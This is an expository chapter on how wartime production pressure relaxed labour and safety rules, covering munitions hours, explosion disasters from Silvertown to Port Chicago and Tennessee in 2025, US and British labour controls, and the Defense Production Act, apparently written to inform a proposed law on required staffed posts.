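Britain heeded the lesson about long hours for about twenty years. In the crisis of early summer 1940, Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Supply, told ordnance factories and contractors on urgent work to run seven days a week until further notice. Most ran two 12-hour shifts, so each worker worked 73½ hours a week, excluding meal breaks. Many workers on the Clyde agreed to 77 hours.

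In *Output and Hours*, an article printed in the *Spectator* on 7 June, Vernon complained that Morrison had ignored "all the teaching of the past". He predicted that a six-day week of 63 hours would produce at least as much as the seven-day week. Pencavel's estimates from the records of 1916 support this prediction, putting the output of the seven-day schedule about a tenth below that of the six-day one.

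The government still had the evidence. In March 1940 the Home Office published a report on women's hours in the first months of the war. Its orders at first allowed 57 hours a week in almost every case, but most employers who applied for renewal proposed 54 or fewer. They rarely asked for Sunday work. But Morrison's factories were under a different ministry, and Vernon thought most people still assumed that working 50% longer would produce 50% more.

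Morrison had some grounds for ordering longer hours. The Committee had always made an exception for short periods, and the men boring shrapnel shells had shown that longer hours could raise output for at least three weeks. With France collapsing, a few weeks may have seemed the only period that mattered. The evidence would have supported an order lasting three or four weeks, but Morrison's had no expiry date and kept the factories on longer hours after the extra time had stopped helping.

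Britain went back to shorter hours. American arms manufacturers reported similar experience when J. Douglas Brown and Helen Baker surveyed them in March 1942. According to Pencavel's summary, the survey identified 48 hours a week as the threshold, and many companies were dissatisfied with weeks of 50 to 58 hours. Schedules of 60 hours or more brought lower productivity, more absences and accidents, and more people leaving their jobs.

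## Explosions in munitions plants and ports

Overlong working weeks gradually reduced output in munitions factories, but a safety lapse where people made or shipped explosives could kill hundreds within seconds. Official inquiries usually followed these disasters, and their findings give some idea of which rules had failed and who had set them aside.

Before some explosions, an authority had formally suspended a rule. In other cases, the rule was still in force but people ignored it to get more done, or nobody had written a rule for the danger. The difference matters for a law on required posts because only a formal suspension leaves an order that someone can challenge or reverse.

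### Silvertown and Halifax, 1917

The chemical company Brunner Mond owned an idle caustic soda works at Silvertown, a crowded district of east London. In 1915 Britain was short of TNT for shells, and the government had the company purify it there despite the company's objections. F. A. Freeth, a company chemist, later recalled warning every month that the plant would blow up sooner or later, and being told that the TNT was worth the risk.

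On the evening of 19 January 1917 a fire at the works reached about 50 tonnes of TNT. The explosion killed 73 people and injured more than 400, although most of the workers had already gone home. The official inquiry could not establish how the fire started, but it concluded that the site was unsuitable for TNT and criticized the managers for storing the explosive in unsafe packaging close to the plant.

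Explosives law had not kept Brunner Mond's Silvertown plant away from houses. TNT is hard to set off, and in 1910 the government had exempted it from the Explosives Act 1875, which controlled where firms could make and store explosives. Britain was then at peace, and few people made TNT in bulk. By 1917 the government had reason to reconsider, since an explosion involving 200 tons of TNT at Faversham, in Kent, had killed 105 people the year before. Brunner Mond never rebuilt the Silvertown plant, and it already had another TNT works in rural Cheshire.

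In peacetime, ships with dangerous cargo could not enter the harbor at Halifax, a Canadian port where Atlantic convoys gathered. The authorities relaxed this rule for munitions ships during the war because German submarines made it risky to wait outside. On the morning of 6 December 1917, the French freighter *Mont-Blanc* entered with a cargo of high explosives and drums of motor fuel on deck. In the narrowest part of the harbor it met the Norwegian steamer *Imo*, which was leaving on the wrong side of the channel. The ships collided at low speed, the fuel spilled and caught fire, and the crew of the *Mont-Blanc* rowed for shore.

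About twenty minutes later the ship exploded with the force of roughly 2.9 kilotons of TNT. At least 1,782 people died and about 9,000 were injured, many of them because they had gone to their windows to watch the fire.

The inquiry blamed the captain and pilot of the *Mont-Blanc* and the naval officer in charge of harbor traffic. Prosecutors charged all three with manslaughter, but no court convicted them. Higher courts later held the two ships equally at fault. The inquiry also noted that the wartime traffic rules did not deal specifically with ships carrying explosives, and urged the naval authorities to write rules that did. The submarine threat made it defensible to let the *Mont-Blanc* in, but nobody had added a compensating measure, such as keeping other ships out of the channel while she passed.

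### Chilwell, 1918, and Bombay, 1944

The government let Viscount Chetwynd build a shell-filling factory at Chilwell, near Nottingham, largely as he chose. TNT was scarce, so the factory mixed it with ammonium nitrate, using machinery that Chetwynd had adapted from other industries. It filled about 19 million shells during the war. On 1 July 1918, about eight tons of TNT exploded there and killed 134 people, only 32 of whom could be identified.

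Investigators never determined the cause of the explosion. Chetwynd suspected sabotage. Later writers have blamed hot weather and lax safety at a factory struggling to meet its targets. That explanation is plausible, but it is not an official finding. The factory resumed work almost at once and reportedly had its most productive week within a month, so any stricter handling rules that followed the explosion did not slow production for long.

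The British freighter *Fort Stikine*, whose cargo led to the Bombay disaster, was already carrying around 1,400 tons of explosives when it loaded thousands of bales of cotton, as well as oil, at Karachi. The cotton went by sea because wartime restrictions kept merchants from sending it to Bombay by rail. The captain, Alexander Naismith, protested at the dangerous mixture but sailed with it. By most accounts, the port of Bombay had also relaxed its peacetime practice of unloading explosives away from the docks, so the ship berthed in Victoria Dock, among other ships and close to crowded streets.

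On 14 April 1944, two days after the Fort Stikine arrived in Bombay, its crew noticed smoke coming from a hold where cotton was stored next to explosives. Firefighters pumped in water for about two hours but could not find the source. No single official had clear authority over the ship, the dock and the fire crews, and nobody ordered the ship sunk or towed out in time. It exploded twice, about half an hour apart. Estimates of the dead range from 800 to 1,300, and about 80,000 people lost their homes.

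The commission of inquiry ruled out sabotage and thought a carelessly dropped cigarette had probably started the fire. It criticized the stowage and the confused command, and accepted that the war had brought explosives into the docks. Wartime limits on rail freight had helped cause the disaster by pushing cotton onto a ship full of ammunition.

### Port Chicago, 1944

Port Chicago was a US Navy pier northeast of San Francisco where sailors loaded bombs, shells and depth charges for the Pacific. The Navy was segregated, and Black sailors did the loading under white officers. Neither group had proper training in handling explosives. Captain Merrill Kinne, who commanded the site, had the safety rules posted at the pier but not in the barracks, because he doubted that the men would understand them.

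The Navy set a target of ten tons an hour through each hatch, the opening to a ship's hold, but the crews averaged closer to eight. Kinne wrote each division's tonnage on a chalkboard, and junior officers bet on whose men would load the most. Sailors later said they were urged to race, then told to slow down when a senior officer appeared.

The longshoremen's union offered experienced men to train the Navy's crews, but the Navy declined. The Coast Guard, which had written regulations for loading military explosives, sent a team under Commander Paul Cronk to supervise the dock. Cronk warned that conditions were ripe for disaster. When the Navy refused to change its methods, he withdrew the team, which left the pier with no supervisors from outside the Navy's chain of command.

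On the night of 17 July 1944, the *E. A. Bryan* lay at the pier with about 4,600 tons of ammunition aboard, and a second ship was being prepared for loading. The first explosion came at 10:18 p.m., and the *Bryan*'s cargo detonated a few seconds later. The blast killed 320 people, about two thirds of them black sailors, and injured at least 390.

A naval court of inquiry could not determine what set off the explosion because everyone on the pier had died. It listed several possible causes, including rough handling, an oversensitive munition and a failure of the loading gear. Kinne defended the chalkboard as ordinary Navy competition. The court did not name the race for tonnage as the cause, and it cleared the officers. The Navy lawyer who summed up the evidence questioned whether black sailors were capable of handling explosives.

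On 9 August officers at nearby Mare Island ordered the surviving crews to load ammunition again, and 258 men refused. Many said they would obey any other order but were afraid of this one. An admiral told them that mutiny in wartime could carry the death penalty, and all but 50 then agreed to work.

The Navy punished both groups. Summary courts-martial convicted the 208 who had backed down and docked their pay. The remaining 50 went on trial together for mutiny, and the court took 80 minutes to convict them all. It sentenced each man to 15 years in prison with hard labor, though the Navy soon shortened most of the terms. Thurgood Marshall, then chief lawyer of the civil rights organization NAACP, attended part of the trial and campaigned for the men. The Navy released nearly all of them in January 1946.

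The Navy let the convictions stand for decades. A Navy review in 1994 declined to overturn them, and in 1999 President Clinton pardoned one survivor, Freddie Meeks. On 17 July 2024, the eightieth anniversary of the explosion, the Secretary of the Navy exonerated the 256 men whose convictions remained. The Navy's lawyers had found that the courts tried the men together despite their conflicting interests and denied them meaningful access to counsel. The trials were also held before the court of inquiry's report was final. That report made 19 recommendations for safer loading, which would have supported the men's claim that they had good reason to be afraid.

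The Navy introduced formal training and certification for ammunition handlers, assigned white sailors to loading as well, and had some munitions redesigned to make them safer to handle. The federal government did not clear a safety zone around the piers until 1968, when it bought out and demolished the town of Port Chicago.

The Navy depended on the men at Port Chicago to load munitions, and their refusal was the kind of check that people at critical posts are supposed to provide. They knew from experience that the work was dangerous, and they stopped. But military law made stopping a crime, and most of them returned to work within days under threat of execution. A law requiring such posts would also have to protect the right to refuse.

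### Which rules had failed

| Disaster | State of the rule | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvertown | No rule covered the site | TNT's exemption in 1910; the inquiry's criticism of the location | Managers could have stored the TNT more safely anyway |
| Halifax | Formally suspended | The peacetime ban on dangerous cargo, relaxed because of submarines | The collision also involved ordinary errors of navigation |
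| Chilwell | Unknown, possibly ignored for output | Later accounts of lax safety and high targets | No official finding on the cause |
| Bombay | Probably suspended | Wartime berthing of explosives ships inside the docks | The mixed cargo and the slow response may have mattered more |
| Port Chicago | In force but ignored for output | Tonnage targets, the betting and the Coast Guard's warning | The inquiry never found the trigger |

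Halifax is the only clear case of formal suspension, and even there the lack of traffic rules did as much harm as the relaxed rule. A ban on suspending safety rules would have made little difference at Port Chicago, where the Coast Guard's regulations stayed in force throughout but Cronk had no power to make the Navy follow them.

The role of production pressure in causing these explosions is easy to overstate. There is good evidence that officers at Port Chicago put speed ahead of safe handling, and that the government knowingly took a risk at Silvertown to get more TNT, but neither inquiry showed that haste had set off the explosion.

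### Munitions plants in 2025 and 2026

Two Russian munitions plants had fatal explosions in October 2025, when the country's arms industry was supplying the war in Ukraine. On 17 October, explosions at the Avangard ammunition plant in Sterlitamak killed three workers. Euromaidan Press' *Explosions kill three at Russian gunpowder production facility, eight injured* (2025) gave safety violations as the suspected cause. Five days later, a blast killed 23 at the Plastmass plant in Kopeysk, which makes explosives for the army. An early report on Telegram blamed Ukrainian drones, but the regional governor ruled that out, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ten killed in explosion at key military plant in Russian Urals* (2025). A week after the blast, The Moscow Times (2025) reported that officials had opened a case on industrial safety violations but had not said what caused the explosion. These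 reports do not establish that anyone broke a rule or that war orders caused either accident.

An explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, a Tennessee manufacturer of military and commercial explosives, killed all 16 people in one building on 10 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it began near the kettles where workers prepared explosive mixtures. According to *Fatal Explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems* (2026), an interim update on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation, operators melted TNT-based explosives in the kettles, dipped plastic pitchers into the liquid and poured it by hand into tubes. Molten TNT can detonate from an impact about as strong as that of a cell phone falling 2.5 feet. Workers said they regularly found screws, rocks and bottle caps in the recycled military explosives they used.

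In March 2026 the Board had still not determined the cause. In April Tennessee OSHA (2026), the state's workplace safety agency, cited the company for 100 violations, 59 of them willful, and fined it $3,133,900. The agency's previous record fine was nearly $380,000. It stressed that it doesn't determine the cause of an accident or who is at fault, and WPLN News reported that its findings left many possible sources of ignition.

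The most revealing citation concerns the building's limits, which the company had set at 40 employees, 10 visitors and 30,000 pounds of explosives. On the morning of the blast, 16 people and about 24,600 pounds of explosives were inside, within those limits. But state inspectors said the company had raised the limits "without documented basis", according to CBS News' *Dozens of safety violations found at Tennessee munitions factory*. The company disputes the agency's findings. If the inspectors are right, the company had relaxed its own rule without an emergency or a government order.

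The state had also granted the building something close to a waiver. In 2016, according to the Board's update, the state fire marshal let the company install an early-detection system, with cameras and heat and smoke detectors, in place of sprinklers. The Board has not said whether sprinklers would have made any difference.

A lawyer for two of the families claims that the company sacrificed its workers for a $120 million military contract. No investigation has supported this. On the day of the explosion, workers in the building were making charges for commercial uses such as mining. Crews there worked eight-hour shifts, far shorter than those in the munitions factories of 1915.

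Weak enforcement is better documented. WKMS's *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st century explosion* (2026) reports that state inspectors had last visited the plant in 2019, found violations, and never returned to check on them. Federal regulators class explosives manufacturing as a "low hazard" industry, so such plants have not been a priority for inspection. A year after the blast, neither the state nor the federal government had announced new rules, even though Washington was by then pressing for more munitions.

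The Tennessee inspectors also faulted the company for having too many people in the building. Besides the ten operators, the dead included managers, supervisors, a maintenance technician and a shipping clerk. Explosives safety depends on keeping people away from the material, and a machine that poured the TNT could have spared some of those who died. A law requiring such a plant to keep people in certain jobs would work against that principle. A government that wanted to remove the workers during a war could call it a safety measure with some justification.

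## Relaxed protections and compulsory work in the Second World War

Most American war workers did not handle explosives, and their main protections were state laws on hours, night work and child labor. A campaign to suspend those laws had begun during the First World War.

### The precedent of 1917

A month after the United States entered the First World War, Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, answered a letter from the superintendent of a South Carolina mill. Writing for the Advisory Commission of the Council of National Defense (1917), which advised the government on mobilization, Gompers agreed that there was a movement to suspend child-labor laws, compulsory-schooling laws, or limits on hours. President Wilson, who also opposed the movement, warned the governor of Pennsylvania in June that relaxing labor laws would weaken the national effort. In August, in *Remarks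 to the General Meeting of the Committee on Labor*, Wilson (1917) said he was "very much alarmed" that one or two state legislatures seemed inclined to set such laws aside even temporarily.

From 1912, most federal contractors could not have laborers and mechanics work more than eight hours a day. An Act of March 1917 let the president suspend this limit in a national emergency if the contractor paid at least time and a half after the eighth hour, and Wilson used this power that spring.

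The overtime condition replaced a ban on long days with a requirement to pay extra for them. The extra pay gave workers some compensation for the protection they lost. It also gave contractors a reason to keep days short, though a weak one where the government covered their costs. The equivalent in a law on required posts would be a fee for each unfilled post, but a wartime government that covered its contractors' costs would end up paying the fee itself.

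Congress lifted the limit on the same terms in 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor. This time the change outlasted the war. When Congress rewrote the law in 1962, it kept the overtime pay and did not restore the limit.

### Permits and blanket laws

Soon after Pearl Harbor, the Departments of Labor, War and Navy met officials from the main war-production states to discuss how far to relax labor standards. The resulting statement, issued in January 1942, recommended a 48-hour week of six eight-hour days for maximum production. It accepted that states might have to relax some rules while industry converted to war work, but not the rules for children under 16. The War and Navy Departments repeated the recommendation on hours at the end of the year.

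The federal government could only advise, because the limits on women's hours were state laws. Some state labor departments already had the power to make emergency exceptions, and legislatures gave it to others. The usual method was a permit for a single plant. California's governor could issue one if an inspection showed that relaxing a rule was essential to the war effort, according to the Women's Bureau's *State Labor Laws for Women* (1945).

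In October 1943, Mary Anderson, head of the Labor Department's Women's Bureau, told a convention of state labor officials how states were handling employers' requests to relax labor rules. Her report appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Laws and Their Administration, 1943* (1945). Many states investigated each request, limited permits to a fixed period and gave them only to plants that were doing war work or were extremely short of staff. Some employers withdrew their requests after officials persuaded them that longer hours would eventually hurt production.

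Even so, New York's permits allowed exceptions for more than 229,000 women in nearly 2,200 war plants over 18 months, mostly for night work or weeks of more than 48 hours. California relaxed its laws for 1,100 firms, about two thirds of them in 1943. Even when a state examines every plant, its permits can cover most of an industry if the reason for granting them, here a labor shortage, applies nearly everywhere.

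Anderson worried more about a second method. In 1943 about 16 states, most of them major industrial ones, passed laws that raised or set aside the maximum hours for women. In seven of these states the new law left no daily or weekly limit, and employers no longer had to show an inspector why the plant needed more time.

The convention's president, Voyta Wrabetz of Wisconsin, was more optimistic. He believed that states were granting exceptions only to individual plants and for limited periods, that the situation was completely under control, and that the basic standards would return automatically. His own strict test was that a state should refuse any relaxation that would reduce production over time. Judging by the 16 state laws that Anderson described, Wrabetz seems to have been generalizing from the more careful states.

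Some of the relaxations had already failed Wrabetz's test. Anderson's agents reported that women in many war plants were far too tired to work efficiently, and that some quit from exhaustion. A New York study found more absence on a six-day week than on a five-day or five-and-a-half-day one. An Illinois delegate at the same meeting described a war industry whose workforce was 60 to 70% female and which could not hire women as fast as they left. These were mostly inspectors' impressions, without output counts like those Vernon had made in Britain. Housework and shortages also made it hard for women to work long weeks, so hours alone may not explain the departures.

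None of these exceptions removed anyone from a post. Employers wanted the rules relaxed because they needed more human labor to run their plants. The permit system is still a useful model for a law on required posts, since each employer had to prove a need and each exception had an end date. But a legislature in a hurry could replace it with a blanket law, as several did within two years of Pearl Harbor.

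### Children at work

States at first protected minors better than they protected women. Several of the 1942 laws that relaxed women's hours expressly excluded anyone under 18, and the exceptions for minors mostly concerned farms, street trades and bowling alleys. This changed in 1943. Beatrice McConnell of the federal Children's Bureau told the convention that 19 states had relaxed some rule for children under 16 that year, and 23 had relaxed one for those aged 16 and 17. Almost two thirds of the states had lowered some standard for minors since the start of 1941.

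Six states passed general acts that let officials modify labor standards for minors, and only New York's excluded children under 16. New Jersey let 16- and 17-year-olds work longer hours and at night, and created a committee to advise on each application. Two states lowered the minimum age for general employment. Most of the new exceptions applied only during the war emergency, and some required proof of a labor shortage.

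Federal child labor law weakened less than state law. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 kept a minimum age of 16 for factory work on goods sold across state lines, and the Children's Bureau made only narrow exceptions. For example, children of 14 and 15 could cut fruit for drying outside school hours, or pack fresh produce until 10 p.m. on days without school, for at most eight weeks a year. At the request of the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Labor also let girls of 16 and 17 work on government contracts, where the minimum age had been 18 for girls and 16 for boys.

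The Children's Bureau's *Wartime Employment of Boys and Girls Under 18* (1943) described young people's rapidly growing employment, long hours and falling high-school enrollment. Some pupils worked a full eight-hour shift after school.

There is much less evidence on violations. Collier's magazine, in *Child Labor During W.W. II* (1943), reported a Children's Bureau figure that the number of minors found working illegally rose by 132% in the fiscal year 1942. Three quarters of these minors were under 16, and 12% were under 12. The count depends on where inspectors looked, and there is no matching count of all working children to calculate a rate. The rise could reflect more children working or more employers willing to break the law.

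The relaxations of 1943 can't have caused the increase, because fiscal 1942 ended in June 1942, before most states had relaxed their rules for minors. A later fall in violations would be just as hard to interpret, because once a state legalizes a child's job, that job no longer counts as a violation.

### More injuries, but not more deaths per hour

Injury figures are better, since tens of thousands of workplaces reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics each year. Kossoris (1944), in *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943*, estimated that 2,414,000 people suffered disabling injuries at work that year and 18,400 died. A disabling injury here could be one that kept someone off work only briefly. The estimates also include farmers and other self-employed people, for whom the data were poor.

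Injury totals exaggerate the change in risk because so many more people were working. In manufacturing, injuries rose by 26% between 1942 and 1943, but hours worked rose by almost as much, so the rate rose only from 19.9 to 20.0 injuries per million hours. *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (Kossoris, 1945) gives the longer series below. The indexes set the 1926 rate at 100, and the last column combines deaths with permanent total disabilities.

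| Year | Disabling injuries, all industries | Manufacturing injury rate (1926 = 100) | Manufacturing rate of death and permanent total disability (1926 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,375,600 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| 1941 | 2,180,200 | 85.8 | 80.3 |
| 1942 | 2,267,700 | 93.5 | 70.7 |
| 1943 | 2,414,000 | 94.4 | 70.7 |
| 1944 | 2,230,400 | 88.3 | 62.8 |

Between 1938 and 1943 the total number of injuries rose by 75% and the injury rate in manufacturing by 32%. Factory work therefore became more dangerous, but the risk grew less than the total number of injuries. The rate of the worst injuries was about the same in 1943 as in 1938, and it fell in 1944. Nearly all of the increase was in temporary injuries. More complete reporting of minor injuries might account for part of it, since they are easier to leave out of a report than deaths.

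The relaxed hours laws don't explain the pattern well. Most of the increase came before the 16 states acted in 1943, and the rate fell the following year while their laws were still in force. The National Park Service's *Hazards on the Home Front* blames haste, unsafe conditions and inexperienced, often untrained workers. Inexperience fits the timing, because the rate climbed as factories hired new workers and fell once hiring slowed. From 1937 the indexes compare the same plants in successive years, so they leave out a new factory's first year, when its workers were probably least experienced. National averages could also hide harm in the plants that ran the longest hours.

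Safety work reduced injuries where someone took responsibility for it. The shipyards' rate fell from 31.5 injuries per million hours in 1943 to 23.6 in 1944, and Kossoris credits much of the fall to the Maritime Commission, the federal agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding. Explosives factories had a rate of only 5.3 in both years, although an unusually large share of their injuries killed or maimed workers.

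### Britain's bargain with its essential workers

The United States relaxed protections mainly to get more hours from people who had chosen their jobs. Britain also told people where to work. From May 1940, Regulation 58A of its emergency defence rules allowed the Minister of Labour to direct anyone in the country to perform any service. The minister, Ernest Bevin, who had built the country's largest trade union, preferred to try persuasion first.

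His main instrument was the Essential Work (General Provisions) Order of 5 March 1941, which applied to firms and plants that the ministry listed, or "scheduled". By the end of the war, this order and related orders for particular industries covered roughly 8.5 million workers.

A worker in a scheduled firm who wanted to leave had to give notice and get permission from a National Service Officer, a local official of the ministry. The employer needed the same official's permission to dismiss anyone except for serious misconduct. Bevin reminded the Commons of this in September 1942, when an MP claimed that the restriction applied only to workers (Hansard, 1942). The leaving certificates of 1915, by contrast, had tied the worker much more tightly than the employer.

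The order also guaranteed workers a wage, even when the firm had no work for them, as long as they were available and willing to do other reasonable jobs. A steady wage mattered a great deal to dockers and building workers, whom employers had often hired by the day. In 1942 the trade magazine Commercial Motor explained that the ministry would not schedule a firm until it had satisfactory arrangements for its workers' welfare, inside and outside the factory.

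Employers and their supporters complained about the cost. In May 1942 an MP told the Commons that the coal industry had paid out £645,000 in guaranteed wages, which he equated with 250,000 to 300,000 lost shifts (Hansard, 1942). His figures don't show that the guarantee caused the losses, since a pit with broken winding gear would have lost its shift anyway and the order only determined who bore the cost.

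Bevin's ministry also tightened discipline. A revised order replaced the original in March 1942, and a further change soon afterwards dealt with absence and persistent lateness. Previously, a worker who stayed away without good reason committed no offence unless he disobeyed specific instructions from an official (Ministry of Labour Gazette, 1942). The ministry removed the need for these instructions so that it could prosecute sooner.

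From 1943 British officials also directed more people into full-time jobs outside the scheduled firms, where the guarantees did not apply. An order in May 1943 protected their employment conditions too, according to the Ministry of Labour Gazette (1943).

### When compelled workers still refused

An order against quitting does not stop workers from striking. Britain had also banned most strikes in 1940, but the Ministry of Labour Gazette (1942) recorded 57 disputes in progress during February 1942, involving about 15,000 people.

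In January of that year, more than a thousand miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent had struck over payment for a difficult coal seam. The government prosecuted them, and magistrates jailed three union officials and fined about a thousand men. The miners stayed on strike, and the local prison could not have held everyone who refused to pay. Within two weeks the government released the officials and the miners won most of what they wanted, and hardly any ever paid the fine.

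The Betteshanger strike is better evidence of the power of people in critical jobs than any staffing rule. Like the South Wales strikers of 1915, the miners could defeat a criminal law because nobody could replace them. They also acted together and had their community's support. The Navy needed the sailors at Port Chicago just as badly, but they were under military law.

### Conscripts in the mines

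Early in the war, the government had let too many miners leave, some for the forces and others for better-paid factory jobs. By late 1943 the mines were badly short of men, and neither appeals nor the return of former miners had filled the gap. Bevin decided to send some of the men due for military service to the mines instead.

From December 1943 the staff of Ernest Bevin, Britain's Minister of Labour, regularly drew a digit at random. Young men whose registration number ended in that digit went to the mines unless they failed a medical examination, won an appeal or already had a skill or post that exempted them. Those who refused could be imprisoned. About 48,000 "Bevin Boys" from every sort of background served in all, including volunteers who chose the mines over the armed forces. After a few weeks' training, most worked on haulage and other support tasks, which freed experienced men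 to cut coal.

The scheme combined compulsion with dilution, and how much coal it yielded is hard to determine. Annual output fell throughout the war, from about 231 million tons in 1939 to about 183 million in 1945, but it might have fallen further without the conscripts, since the workforce was aging, equipment was wearing out and some miners were striking over pay. The conscripts were too few to replace the regular miners, who kept their bargaining power and won better wage terms through large coalfield strikes in early 1944.

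Bevin Boys received a miner's pay but no uniform or service medals. Unlike returning soldiers, they had no right to get their old jobs back. A government that drafted operators into power stations could treat them the same way, particularly if it saw the draft as a stopgap until it had working automation.

### American controls without a labor draft

The United States never gave any official Bevin's power to order civilians into jobs. President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to allocate workers among the forces, industry and farms, but Congress had not authorized it to compel them, and it worked mostly through employers.

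That September the Commission restricted job changes in the West's lumber camps and nonferrous metal mines, and it later extended similar plans to areas with labor shortages across the country. A worker could legally quit an essential job, but he needed a "statement of availability" from his old employer or the federal employment service. Without one, other employers covered by the plan would not hire him for a set period, often 60 days. Men of military age also risked losing their draft deferment.

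The Commission often asked employers to make better use of the workers they already had. A delegate told the 1943 convention that a Michigan firm had asked for 800 women. State inspectors and the Commission first asked whether the plant was fully using its existing workforce, and then which jobs women could do without harming their health. A regulator could ask the first question of any employer that wants to leave a required post empty because it cannot find staff.

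American workers got less security than British workers in return for staying in their jobs, but they kept their right to overtime pay. In February 1943 Roosevelt ordered a minimum 48-hour week in areas short of labor. He left in place the Fair Labor Standards Act's rule of time and a half after 40 hours, so a covered worker on the new schedule earned 52 hours' pay for 48 hours' work. Unions that had promised not to strike often won contract terms requiring existing members to stay in the union. Wage controls offset some of these gains by limiting increases in hourly pay.

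Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again a year later. Supporters argued that soldiers had no choice about where they served and that civilians should share the burden. Both main union federations opposed compulsion, and so did leading business groups, which did not want officials deciding whom they employed. In February 1945 the House passed a bill that would have required men aged 18 to 45 to take or keep essential work. The Senate rejected the final version 46 to 29 in April, weeks before victory in Europe.

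A democracy can conscript labor, as Britain did with its unions' cooperation. Britain was in far greater danger than the United States in 1940 and had almost no spare workers by 1943. In October 1943, Anderson told the American convention that a national enrollment of women was still unnecessary while some women who wanted work had none. Federal power over American miners was also limited. When about half a million coal miners went on strike in 1943, the government took over the mines, but it still needed the miners to work them and eventually accepted a settlement that raised their earnings.

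### What lapsed after 1945

In the United States, the War Manpower Commission lifted its job controls in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, and closed the next month. Most state exceptions to the limits on women's working hours had end dates tied to the war and lapsed in the same period, so the limits returned without a new order. In Britain, the craft customs that unions gave up during the war could return only by a government order, which was never made. Many American states still limited women's hours in the 1960s, when federal law against sex discrimination began to remove the limits because they also kept women out of jobs.

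Restoring prewar rules did not bring back the prewar workforce or its experience, and safety took longer to recover than the law did. Annual injuries did not fall below two million until 1948, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Injuries in the United States During 1948* (1950) found most injury rates still well above those of 1938 to 1940.

Britain released its workers more slowly. The ministry withdrew most Essential Work Orders in stages during 1945 and 1946, but coal was still scarce, and the last Bevin Boys did not leave the mines until 1948. In October 1947, during an economic crisis, the Labour government brought back some control over civilian jobs by requiring most people looking for work to go through an employment exchange. Officials could again direct them to jobs, but seldom did. These controls lasted until 1950, and the wartime ban on strikes lasted until 1951.

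## What the US Defense Production Act can override

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, after North Korea invaded the South that June and President Truman asked for new powers over industry. Most American labor controls had by then been gone for five years. The act is probably the first law a president would use to speed up production in a war, so a law on required posts would have to stay in force even when the act is used.

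The original Act had seven parts, called titles. Four of them let Truman requisition property, fix wages and prices, control credit and intervene in labor disputes. Congress let those four lapse in 1953, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). Titles I, III and VII remain.

### Orders, money and agreements

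Title I allows the government to put its orders ahead of a company's other orders. If a factory has promised its next ten transformers to a property developer and the Defense Department then places an order rated "DO", the factory must accept it and build the military's transformers first. An order rated "DX", which the government reserves for a few top programs, would go ahead of both. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Department rates virtually all its eligible contracts, so most uses of this power are routine.

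Under the same title, the president can also allocate materials, services and facilities across the whole market, as officials did with scarce metals in the Second World War. Neenan and Nicastro, relying on a 2019 federal report, found no use of this power since the end of the Cold War. But in April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

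Title III lets the government lend to manufacturers, guarantee their loans, promise to buy their products, and install equipment in their factories. Title VII contains definitions and two protections for firms. One covers voluntary agreements, in which rival companies coordinate their work in ways that might otherwise violate antitrust and contract law, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains. The other, section 707, shields a firm from damages or penalties that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

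Congress has greatly widened what a president can use these powers for. In 1950 "national defense" meant the armed forces, atomic energy and closely related work. It now includes energy production, disaster relief and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. That fairly describes the Act's purposes, but widening them doesn't give the president a new kind of power.

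### Whether any part reaches labor or safety law

No part of the Act expressly lets the president waive a labor, safety or staffing law. Priority orders under Title I cover contracts "other than contracts of employment", so the president can use one to make a company deliver transformers but not to make anyone work there.

Neenan and Nicastro treat the employment limit as applying to the allocation power too. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the allocation clause covers "services", lets the president attach conditions, and doesn't repeat the words about employment. But it would be odd if Congress had barred the government from commandeering workers in one clause and allowed it in the next. Title III permits purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law", with one exception. That phrase frees the government from rules on how it buys things, but doesn't change the rules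 on how a seller must run its plant.

The liability shield in Section 707 is harder to dismiss because it covers harm that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance. Suppose a company removes the guards from its machines to finish a rated order for pumps on time, and a machinist loses a hand. The company could argue that the deadline caused the injury. But the order required it to deliver pumps, not to remove the guards. The company also had a lawful alternative, because the Commerce Department's rules require a firm that can't meet the date on a rated order to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can manage.

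Neenan and Nicastro conclude that the shield doesn't give contractors blanket immunity for injuries to third parties. They cite Hercules v. United States (1996), in which the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for what they had paid to settle veterans' claims.

For a law that requires certain posts to be staffed, the Act's funding powers may matter more than its power to issue orders. Although a president couldn't use the Act to excuse a power company from keeping an operator on shift, he could use Title III to pay for a control system that makes the operator unnecessary, and even have the government install it. The staffing rule would still be in force, but the company would then have a strong reason to ask Congress to repeal it.

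### The steel mills, 1952

Truman reached the limits of his powers while the original Act was still largely intact. In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike over pay, and he feared that a stoppage would cut off ammunition for the troops in Korea. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills.

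When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, he claimed that his office gave him the power to do so and did not use the Defense Production Act. The Act's title on labor disputes relied mainly on voluntary conferences and barred any action inconsistent with federal labor standards. Its title on requisition allowed the government to take property, but the government's lawyers considered the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis.

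The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and neither allowed this seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. After the ruling, the workers struck for 53 days.

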